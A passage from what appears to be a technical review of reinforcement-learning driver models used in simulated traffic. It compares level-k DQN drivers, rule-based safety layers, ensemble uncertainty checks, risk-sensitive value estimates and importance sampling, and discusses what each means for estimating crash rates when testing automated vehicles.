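Köprülü and Yıldız then tested every driver in 1,050 episodes per type of traffic. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

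| Surrounding traffic | Level-1 | Level-2 | Level-3 | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level below | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% | not applicable |
| Drivers of the same kind | 20.7% | 6.9% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3 | 37.1% | 3.9% | 6.1% | 1.5% |

The level-1 driver did well in the traffic it had trained in, but it crashed in 20.7 percent of episodes among copies of itself and in more than a third of episodes in mixed traffic. Of its 390 crashes in mixed traffic, 350 were collisions with the car in front. The 20.7 percent figure is favourable because, for each level, Köprülü and Yıldız tested five versions saved near the end of training and kept the one that had the fewest accidents among copies of itself.

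These results matter for any simulator that mixes levels on one road, because a driver's low crash rate in the traffic it trained in is a poor guide to how it will behave in mixed traffic.

The dynamic driver did better in mixed traffic partly because it was the only one that had trained there. A fair comparison would include an ordinary DQN that trained in the same mixture and chose driving actions directly. Without one, we can't tell whether choosing between levels helps or whether training in varied traffic is enough. The dynamic driver also chooses a level from the current observation alone. It keeps no record that a particular car failed to give way a moment ago, so it adapts to the current scene rather than to individual drivers.

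Köprülü and Yıldız argue that the dynamic driver is more realistic because it crashes less, but its crash rate is still far above that of real drivers. It crashes in 1.5 percent of episodes on a road of about 300 metres, or roughly 80,000 times per million miles, while the American average that Albaba and Yildiz cite is 2. Merging is more dangerous than ordinary driving, but that can hardly explain a 40,000-fold difference. Köprülü and Yıldız also used the I-80 recordings only to set the conditions for the simulation, and did not compare individual merging decisions with those of the recorded drivers.

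### One learned driver among rule-based cars

Most other experiments train a single vehicle in traffic that follows fixed rules. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 such studies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. More than 80 percent used methods that, like the DQN, learn from experience without building a model of the environment.

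Hoel and colleagues directly compared a learned driver with a rule-based one. They used Double DQN to control a 16.5-metre lorry on a three-lane highway with eight cars around it. The slower cars started in front and the faster ones behind, so the lorry had to overtake while allowing for traffic approaching from behind.

The rule-based driver combined two widely used models. The intelligent driver model (IDM) sets the speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. MOBIL, a lane-change model, moves the vehicle over if it could accelerate more in the new lane and the car behind would not have to brake harder than 4 metres per second squared.

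Hoel and colleagues trained one version of the DQN to choose lanes while the IDM controlled speed, and another to control both. They scored each version by multiplying the share of the 800-metre road it completed by the ratio of its average speed to the rule-based driver's. A score above 1 means that the version did better than the rule-based driver.

| Driver | Episodes without a collision | Score |
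|---|---|---|
| Lane only, convolutional network | 100% | 1.01 |
| Speed and lane, convolutional network | 100% | 1.10 |
| Lane only, ordinary network | 98% | 0.98 |
| Speed and lane, ordinary network | 86% | 0.96 |

With the same speed control, the learned lane changes were about as good as MOBIL's. Controlling both speed and lane made the lorry 10 percent faster, and Hoel and colleagues conclude that the two decisions should be made together. But part of the gain may have come from the learned driver regaining speed faster after being held up, because it could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, while their settings limited the IDM to 0.7.

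The lane-only version first learned never to change lane, which avoided every collision but often left it stuck behind slow cars. It took about 600,000 training iterations to perform as well as the rules, and by the end of training it changed lane in about 1 percent of its decisions. The version that also controlled speed at first accelerated nearly all the time, which earned a high immediate reward but led to many rear-end collisions. It braked often only later in training.

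The reward also needed careful design. When Hoel and colleagues removed the penalty for changing lanes, the driver kept requesting lane changes in opposite directions and drove between two lanes.

They also applied the method, unchanged, to overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic. The lorry passed the slower vehicle in every test episode without a collision. In both settings, though, the surrounding vehicles always stayed in their lanes, so the lorry never had to react to a car cutting in.

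An experiment in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (Zhang, Li and Zhou, 2026) shows more clearly what planning several moves can add. A car starts directly alongside the ego vehicle, travelling at the same speed. MOBIL will not change lane because the other car is in the way, and it doesn't adjust the speed to reach a gap, so the ego vehicle could wait beside the other car indefinitely.

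Zhang and colleagues used a parametrised DQN, which adds a second network that outputs an exact acceleration for each of three choices (left, right or stay). The DQN then picks the choice with the highest value. This avoids a fixed list of braking and acceleration levels. Their vehicle learned to speed up, pass the car alongside and then move into the gap in front of it.

The learned driver had no collisions in 100 test episodes in each of four scenes, without any separate safety rule. Zhang and colleagues also measured the time left before a collision if both vehicles kept their current speeds. That time fell to 4.7 seconds or less in every scene with the combination of MOBIL and the IDM, but never below 9.3 seconds with the learned driver.

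The scenes were very simple, each with two to four other vehicles with fixed starting positions, most of them driving at a constant speed. A network trained for thousands of episodes on nearly the same scene should learn to avoid crashing in it, so these results are better evidence that the network can perform the manoeuvre than that it would be safe in varied traffic.

### What safety rules add

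An overestimated action value does less harm if a separate rule can block the action. In *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues combined a DQN with such a rule on a simulated three-lane highway with up to 12 other cars. The DQN chooses to stay in lane, move left or move right, and a rule-based controller sets the speed.

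Before a lane change, the program predicts the paths of the ego vehicle and the cars in the target lane, assuming that those cars keep their speed and lane. If any predicted distance between them and the ego vehicle falls below a threshold, the program cancels the lane change and the ego vehicle stays in its lane.

The replay memory has two halves, one for lane changes and one for staying in lane, and each training batch takes half its samples from each. This keeps the rarer lane changes from being outnumbered by ordinary driving in training.

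Wang and colleagues drove ten laps of about 7 kilometres with each of four policies:

| Policy | Laps without a collision | Lane changes per lap | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 6 of 10 | 152.6 | 44.6 mph |
| Hand-written rules | 6 of 10 | 8.4 | 45.2 mph |
| DQN | 2 of 10 | 37.4 | 46.2 mph |
| DQN with safety rule | 8 of 10 | 8.8 | 47.0 mph |

The improvement from two safe laps to eight is unlikely to be pure luck, but ten laps are far too few to separate eight from the six achieved by the hand-written rules. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Wang and colleagues write that all four policies used the same low-level corrector, the part of the program that cancels dangerous lane changes, so the plain DQN may have lacked the rule only during training. Even with the rule, two of the ten laps ended in a collision. The rule's prediction fails as soon as another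 car brakes or changes lane.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, ran a much larger comparison in CARLA. Their rule calculates a safe distance, the gap a following vehicle needs to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. The program checks this distance for the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes to determine which actions are allowed.

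The simplest way to apply the rule is to check the actions from highest value to lowest and take the first one that passes. Yan and colleagues instead use up to 11 DQNs. One selects from all the actions, and each of the others is trained without one or two of them. If the rule rejects the first network's choice, a network trained without that action selects next.

They also built a harder version of each test, in which nearby cars sometimes force their way into the ego vehicle's lane. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a collision.

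| Test | DQN alone | DQN with rule | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road | 8.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Taking an exit | 62.1% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two-lane road, forced lane changes | 5.0% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 62.0% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Taking an exit, forced lane changes | 27.5% | 66.6% | 92.7% |

In ordinary traffic, the rule prevented nearly every collision. But when cars forced their way in on the two-lane road, the vehicle crashed in 62 percent of episodes even with the rule, because keeping a safe distance from the car ahead helps little when another car suddenly enters the gap.

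Much of the improvement in that test came from a better rule. Among other changes, Yan and colleagues made the basic check cover both lanes when a car is close to the line between them. With the adjusted rule applied in the ordinary way, 87.5 percent of episodes were free of collisions. The full method raised this to 92.9 percent. On a road with more than two lanes, the full method had no collisions in ordinary traffic but crashed in 13.4 percent of episodes with forced lane changes.

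The plain DQN in this study is a weak baseline. Hoel and colleagues' best networks completed every test episode without a safety rule, so the plain DQN's 91 percent crash rate on a two-lane road probably reflects its training and inputs as much as the method. Speeds were also low for a highway, since the ego vehicle was limited to 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour) and could stop from that speed in just over 8 metres. The program read the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator, so the rule never had to work with faulty sensor data.

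A policy can also avoid collisions without completing its manoeuvre. In the ordinary exit test, the DQN with the rule avoided collisions in 99.7 percent of episodes but took the exit in only 42.3 percent, compared with 80.2 percent for the full method. The rule can block a dangerous lane change, but the learned policy still has to get into position early enough to make a safe one.

When several safeguards work together, it is hard to credit the learning method at all. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) describes automated vehicles that learn together to form platoons, groups of vehicles that follow one another closely. None of the three learning methods in the study had a collision in 100 test episodes, whatever the share of automated vehicles on the road.

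A separate controller kept a safe distance to the vehicle ahead, and a rule blocked any lane change that would leave less than 2.5 seconds until a possible collision. Another part of the program stopped two vehicles from taking the same gap. Rule-based lane-changing drivers crashed in up to 2 percent of episodes, mostly while changing lanes or merging.

A designer can also build safety into the reward by penalizing risky behaviour, as Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026) did in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*. They compared DQN, Double DQN and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly, on joining a platoon in the next lane. Every half second, the vehicle either changed lane or chose one of five accelerations.

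PPO did best, joining successfully in about 98 percent of attempts and colliding in fewer than 1 percent, but it needed more decisions to complete the manoeuvre. Yin and colleagues attribute its success largely to the penalties. An external safety controller also prevented collisions effectively, but its interventions could make joining less efficient.

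## What the errors mean for safety testing in simulation

Engineers who test an automated vehicle in simulation judge whether it is safe enough by counting collisions and near misses. Errors in the simulated drivers' action values can change that judgment even when the vehicle stays the same. If the drivers overestimate the value of moving into tight gaps, they cut in recklessly, and the vehicle may fail in situations it would rarely meet on a real road. If they underestimate that value, they drive timidly, and the test can miss real hazards.

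Suppose a car cuts in front of the vehicle under test while driving 5 metres per second slower, and the vehicle brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 2.5 metres while the vehicle brakes to the car's speed, in addition to the distance it closes before it starts to brake. A sound vehicle reacts in half a second and needs a gap of 5 metres, while a faulty one takes a second and a half and needs 10 metres. Suppose also that real drivers cut in with gaps of 7 metres or more.

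| Smallest gap the simulated drivers accept | Sound vehicle | Faulty vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m (reckless) | some collisions | some collisions |
| 7 m (realistic) | no collisions | some collisions |
| 12 m (timid) | no collisions | no collisions |

In reckless traffic both vehicles fail, and in timid traffic both pass.

The measured collision rate also depends on how often simulated drivers make dangerous manoeuvres. In the earlier example of Boltzmann exploration, overestimating the value of entering a gap by 3 raised the driver's probability of entering from 0.7 to 12 percent. If the vehicle under test collides in one in 20 such manoeuvres, its measured rate rises from 0.35 to 6 collisions per thousand encounters.

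*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) warns that unrealistic scenarios can distort test results, and requires simulated cars to respect physical limits on speed and acceleration. These limits rule out physically impossible manoeuvres, but they still allow a car to cut in at 4 metres.

### A test of two controllers

Li and colleagues used their level-k drivers to test two vehicle controllers, the Stackelberg controller and the one that scores all 49 pairs of moves. For each number of cars on the road, they ran 10,000 simulations of 200 seconds. They recorded a violation if any car entered the vehicle's safe zone, a box 6 metres long and 2 metres wide, so a violation can be a near miss.

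Neither controller had any violations in traffic made up only of level-0 drivers, who never change lane. The researchers then mixed 10 percent level-0, 60 percent level-1 and 30 percent level-2 drivers, proportions they based on an experiment on human reasoning. In this traffic, both controllers had many violations. With 20 cars, the two-move controller had a violation in 31.8 percent of runs. Both controllers would have passed a test that used only level-0 traffic, and the results would have given no reason to prefer either.

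Two situations caused many of the violations. In one, the vehicle pulled out to overtake just as the car ahead pulled out. In the other, the vehicle and a car from the far lane moved into the middle lane at the same time. The two-move controller assumes that every other car will keep its lane and speed, so it cannot predict either situation.

The simulated drivers may cause some of the violations. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their level-k drivers had much lower violation rates than the controllers. However, they measured the drivers' rates with level-1 drivers in level-0 traffic and level-2 drivers in level-1 traffic. Köprülü and Yıldız's results show that a low rate in familiar traffic is a poor predictor of the rate in mixed traffic. A fairer comparison would put a level-1 or level-2 driver in the tested vehicle's place in the same mix of traffic.

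Li and colleagues also tuned the two-move controller against these drivers. They raised the weight of the first move relative to the second from 2 to 2.5. The vehicle falls back on the level-0 rules when another car is in a certain zone, and they lengthened that zone from 21 to 23 metres. With 20 cars, the violation rate fell from 31.8 to 27.5 percent.

If each figure comes from 10,000 runs, the difference has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a drop of 4.3 points. Choosing the best of many settings exaggerates the gain because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates, as Q-learning does, but with this many runs the exaggeration should be small.

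Running more simulations doesn't correct errors in how the simulated drivers behave. The best length for the fallback zone depends on how abruptly other cars cut in. If real drivers leave less room than the simulated ones, a zone of 23 metres may be too short.

Such errors also affect the balance between safety and speed. Li and colleagues tried several versions of the objective

$$R = -p_1\,\bar{c} + p_2\,\frac{\bar{v} - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

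where $\bar{c}$ is the violation rate, $\bar{v}$ is the average speed, and the designer chooses the weights $p_1$ and $p_2$. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a speed range of 36 kilometres per hour, preventing one percentage point of violations is worth a loss of 0.84 kilometres per hour. If half the violations occur only because of faulty simulated drivers, the vehicle may give up that speed for half the safety benefit.

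These drivers learned from tables. With a DQN, overestimation would add to the other possible errors.

### Errors that pass up the levels

A flawed level-1 driver affects the level-2 driver's training as well as the tests in which it appears, because the level-2 driver trains in traffic made up of level-1 copies. In the highway model of Albaba and Yildiz, 125 cars use the same network, so they all misjudge the same gap in the same way. Real drivers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

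The error can change direction. A level-2 driver who trains among reckless cars learns to keep large gaps and brake early, which is sensible there but timid on a real road. A level-3 driver who trains among timid cars can learn that pushing in is safe because the others always give way. No experiment here isolates this effect, but the choice of level-0 rules could cause it. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a level-0 driver who plans as though all other vehicles were standing still, and describes it as an aggressive driver who expects everyone to yield. Albaba and Yildiz's level-0 drivers stay in their lane and brake for the car ahead. Level-1 drivers in the two models therefore learn to expect opposite behaviour from others.

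Köprülü and Yıldız found that drivers' collision rates in the traffic they trained in rose slightly with each level. Li and colleagues also found more violations at level-2 than at level-1, and suggest that level-1 traffic is harder to predict. Inherited errors could produce the same pattern, so crash rates alone do not measure how much error passes from one level to the next. A designer could separate the two explanations by training several level-1 networks from different random starting weights, then training a level-2 driver against each. Large differences between the level-2 drivers would be evidence of inherited errors.

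It can also matter when training stops. Köprülü and Yıldız report that their drivers sometimes stayed on the ramp, or remained stopped after the traffic had started moving again. At level-1, the average reward dropped suddenly around the 200th and 900th episodes, then recovered as exploration got the drivers moving. A designer who saved the network during such a drop would fill the next level's road with cars that stop for no reason.

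More varied traffic would make a test depend less on one network's mistakes. *Driver modeling using a continuous policy space* (2023) extends level-k reasoning from the usual two or three policies to a continuous range. This adds variety but would not remove an error that all the policies share.

### How many miles a crash rate needs

Albaba and Yildiz write that their wider view of the road brings simulated crash rates down to realistic levels, and cite an American average of 2 crashes per million miles. Their tests were far too short to show this. They tested three levels at 11 traffic densities, with 100 runs of 100 seconds for each combination, for a total of 330,000 seconds. In that time, the ego driver covers about 2,520 miles at the midpoint speed and 5,040 at the maximum.

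If crashes happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound for a test without crashes:

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

Even if the ego driver never crashed in 5,040 miles, the upper bound on its crash rate would be about 600 crashes per million miles. A driver 100 times as dangerous as the average American would finish the test without a crash more than a third of the time.

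Counting crashes among all the cars would help, but not enough. With an average of 100 cars on the road, the total distance is at most 504,000 miles and the bound is about 6 crashes per million miles. Most of those drivers would also be from the level below the one being tested.

At each density, the ego driver covers at most 153 miles per level in 100 runs, so a single crash would give a rate of more than 6,500 per million miles. The tests can support the claim that these drivers crash less than those in earlier models, but showing that they crash no more often than people do would take 1.5 million miles without a crash, or at least 980,000 runs of 100 seconds. The national average also includes crashes caused by things this simulator leaves out, such as ice and drunkenness, so a realistic rate for the simulated highway might be lower.

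The same formula gives the 2016 estimate of 275 million test miles, at a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles its driverless cars had covered by June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers.

The two mileages are almost equal, but the estimate assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so Waymo's mileage is far better evidence about injuries than about deaths. The injury results may not apply to fatal crashes, which more often involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or oncoming traffic. A new version of the software also starts with no road miles, which is one reason simulation remains useful even for a company this experienced.

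### Flagging unfamiliar situations

A DQN outputs seven action values whether or not it has seen anything like the current situation. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ten networks instead of one and used their disagreement as a warning. Each network's estimate has two parts:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\,p_k(s,a)$$

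The program trains $f_k$ but leaves a second network, $p_k$, at its random starting weights. $\beta$ sets how much $p_k$ influences the estimate. Where there are enough data, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$, and the ten estimates agree. Elsewhere, the random effect of $p_k$ remains, so the estimates differ.

The researchers measured the disagreement as the standard deviation of the ten values divided by their mean. In ordinary highway traffic, it settled at around 0.01 for the chosen action, so they blocked any action with a disagreement above 0.02. If no action passed, the vehicle stayed in its lane and braked hard.

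They tried the method on a simulated lorry that had trained only among moving cars with desired speeds of 15 to 35 metres per second:

- **A stopped car.** The lorry approached at 25 metres per second, with slower traffic preventing a lane change. Ordinary braking would have needed 312 metres, but the lorry could see only 200 metres ahead. Hard braking needed 78 metres. A single DQN braked too late and crashed. The ensemble's disagreement exceeded the threshold as soon as the car came into view, and the lorry braked hard in time.
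- **A speeding car.** A car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The DQN changed lane in front of it, causing a collision. The ensemble also gave lane changes the highest values, but its disagreement about them was above 0.025. The lorry braked gently in its lane until the car had passed.

Training the ensemble took 72 hours, compared with 36 for the single network.

The method detects disagreement among the ten networks, so it can miss an error that they all share. Overestimation can even keep it from blocking an action. With a mean value of 38 and a standard deviation of 1, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.026 and the program blocks the action. If every network's estimate is too high by 29, the ratio falls to 0.015 and the program allows the action. Hoel and colleagues used the Double DQN target, which should reduce overestimation.

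They applied the check to the vehicle they controlled. A simulator could apply it to the surrounding cars and record every moment at which a driver was in an unfamiliar situation. It would be better to train the drivers further on these situations and repeat the test than to discard the runs, because a test is most likely to find a hazard in unusual situations.

### Values that account for risk

An action value is an average, so it can be high even when the action carries a small chance of disaster. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) trained networks to estimate the whole distribution of returns. A risk-sensitive driver can then choose the action with the highest conditional value-at-risk, which is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. This is the ordinary average when $\alpha = 1$ and covers only the worse half of outcomes when $\alpha = 0.5$.

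The researchers tested this on a 12-metre lorry at an intersection where obstacles hide the crossing traffic. These are the results in sparse traffic:

| Method | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.7% | 15.9 s |
| Distribution of returns, $\alpha = 1$ | 10.8% | 15.8 s |
| Distribution of returns, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.1% | 24.0 s |

The reward was 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision, with a discount factor of 0.95 per second. If every run takes the average time, crossing fast has an expected value of about 3.5, compared with 2.9 for slowing down, so an ordinary driver accepts the risk. In the worse half of outcomes, the share of collisions doubles to 21.6 percent and the value of crossing fast drops to about 2.5, so the risk-sensitive driver slows down. The ordinary driver would crash in about a tenth of the runs even if its value estimates were perfectly accurate.

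A full ensemble of such networks can flag both risky and unfamiliar situations. In denser traffic, the ensemble had no collisions in 1,000 test episodes with both checks switched on, while a plain DQN collided in 4.0 percent. However, the average crossing time rose from 31.7 to 48.9 seconds, and training took 96 hours instead of 12. By the formula above, a collision rate as high as 0.3 percent is still plausible after 1,000 episodes without a collision. Hoel and colleagues also made the crossing cars ignore the lorry, to produce more collisions and make the policies easier to compare. The percentages are therefore not estimates of collision rates on a real road.

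Risk sensitivity is more useful for the vehicle under test than for the traffic around it. If every surrounding driver avoided risk this strongly, the traffic would be timid and testing would miss hazards. A designer could train drivers with several values of $\alpha$ and mix them, but would need recorded traffic to choose the proportions.

### Making rare events happen more often

Simulating ordinary traffic for millions of miles uses most of the computing time on moments when nothing happens. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent, then corrects for this in the result:

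$$\text{estimated collision rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $x_i$ is what the other drivers do in encounter $i$, $p$ is its natural probability, $q$ is its probability in the test, and $c_i$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 encounters, and the vehicle collides in 5 percent of these cut-ins. An ordinary test of 10,000 encounters would probably contain no collisions. If the program raises the frequency of cut-ins to one in ten, the same test contains about 50 collisions. Each counts as a thousandth of a collision, which gives the correct rate of 5 per million encounters.

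In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated cars to decide when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one to make. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the network learned from the critical ones. Their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The result depends on the accuracy of the natural probability $p$, which Feng and colleagues based on recorded driving. If a designer takes $p$ from a DQN driver instead, errors in the action values directly distort the result. Under Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 1, overestimating the value of a rare action by 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. The estimated collision rate would then be about 20 times too high, however many encounters the program simulates.

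### Recorded traffic and official requirements

A designer can correct such frequencies by comparing them with recorded traffic, provided the designer has not already used the recordings to build or adjust the simulated drivers. Albaba and Yildiz met this condition with the I-80 data. But if a designer keeps changing the reward weights until the simulated drivers match I-80, those recordings no longer provide an independent test.

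Comparing how often drivers accept gaps of each size would be more useful for safety testing than comparing how often they accelerate or brake. Even then, the recordings include too little driving to confirm a crash rate. The I-80 recordings cover about 500 metres of road, so the 1,835 drivers travelled about 570 miles in total. At 2 crashes per million miles, they would be expected to have about 0.001 crashes.

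The UN rules of June 2026 make manufacturers responsible for showing that their virtual tests are credible. Earlier guidelines from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving*, list five properties to examine: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. They also combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and monitoring of vehicles in use.

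Whether a simulated driver is good enough depends on the purpose of the test. The match that Albaba and Yildiz found with recorded drivers reasonably supports using their model to search for awkward situations, which engineers can then examine one by one. It would not justify using the model to report a collision rate per million miles.

### Other ways to train simulated drivers

Two common alternatives to level-k DQNs are self-play with policy gradients and imitation of recorded drivers. They avoid some of the errors described here and introduce others:

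| Possible error | Level-k DQN | Self-play with policy gradients | Imitation of recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation from taking a maximum | yes | no | no |
| Divergence from off-policy bootstrapping | yes | much less likely | no |
| Errors inherited from a lower level | yes | no | no |
| Habits that work only among copies of the same driver | less likely | yes | no |
| Drift into situations missing from the recordings | no | no | yes |

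A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. If an action leads to a better return than the average for that situation, the method makes it more likely. The method usually still learns an estimate of each situation's value, and that estimate can be wrong, but it does not choose actions by looking for the highest estimated value. It also trains mainly on actions taken by the current policy.

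In self-play, all the drivers use the policy being trained, so there are no separate levels. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) describes a policy trained this way on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without human data. The policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation and outperformed earlier methods on three driving benchmarks.

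This is strong evidence that self-play can produce capable drivers, and the researchers also found the policy realistic when they compared it with human driving. But a driver this reliable may be too good for a safety test, because real traffic includes people who misjudge gaps. Testing a vehicle only among competent drivers doesn't show that it can cope with such people. Copies of one policy can also settle on habits that human drivers don't have, such as always letting the car on the left go first.

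Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce what recorded drivers did. It needs no reward function or action values, and it should get the frequency of common manoeuvres about right. Its main weakness is that small errors accumulate. If a simulated driver has a 1 percent chance at each step of doing something no recorded driver would do, it has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. It may then be in a situation that the recordings don't cover. Recordings also contain very few crashes, and none of them show how people respond to a new automated vehicle that drives unlike a human. Adding a penalty for driving unlike a human to self-play could combine the strengths of both methods, although the designer would have to choose the size of the penalty.

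Tian and colleagues keep the levels but don't learn action values. They thought the 2016 reinforcement learning method needed too much computation for intersections. Their program predicts what drivers one level down will do, searches every sequence of actions over a short horizon and picks the best. A network then learns to imitate these choices, which makes simulation fast enough for 30 vehicles on a road system with 15 intersections. The search compares calculated rewards instead of noisy estimates, so it avoids Q-learning's overestimation. But it ignores anything beyond the horizon, and each level still responds to the one below, so an unrealistic level-0 driver would affect every level above it.
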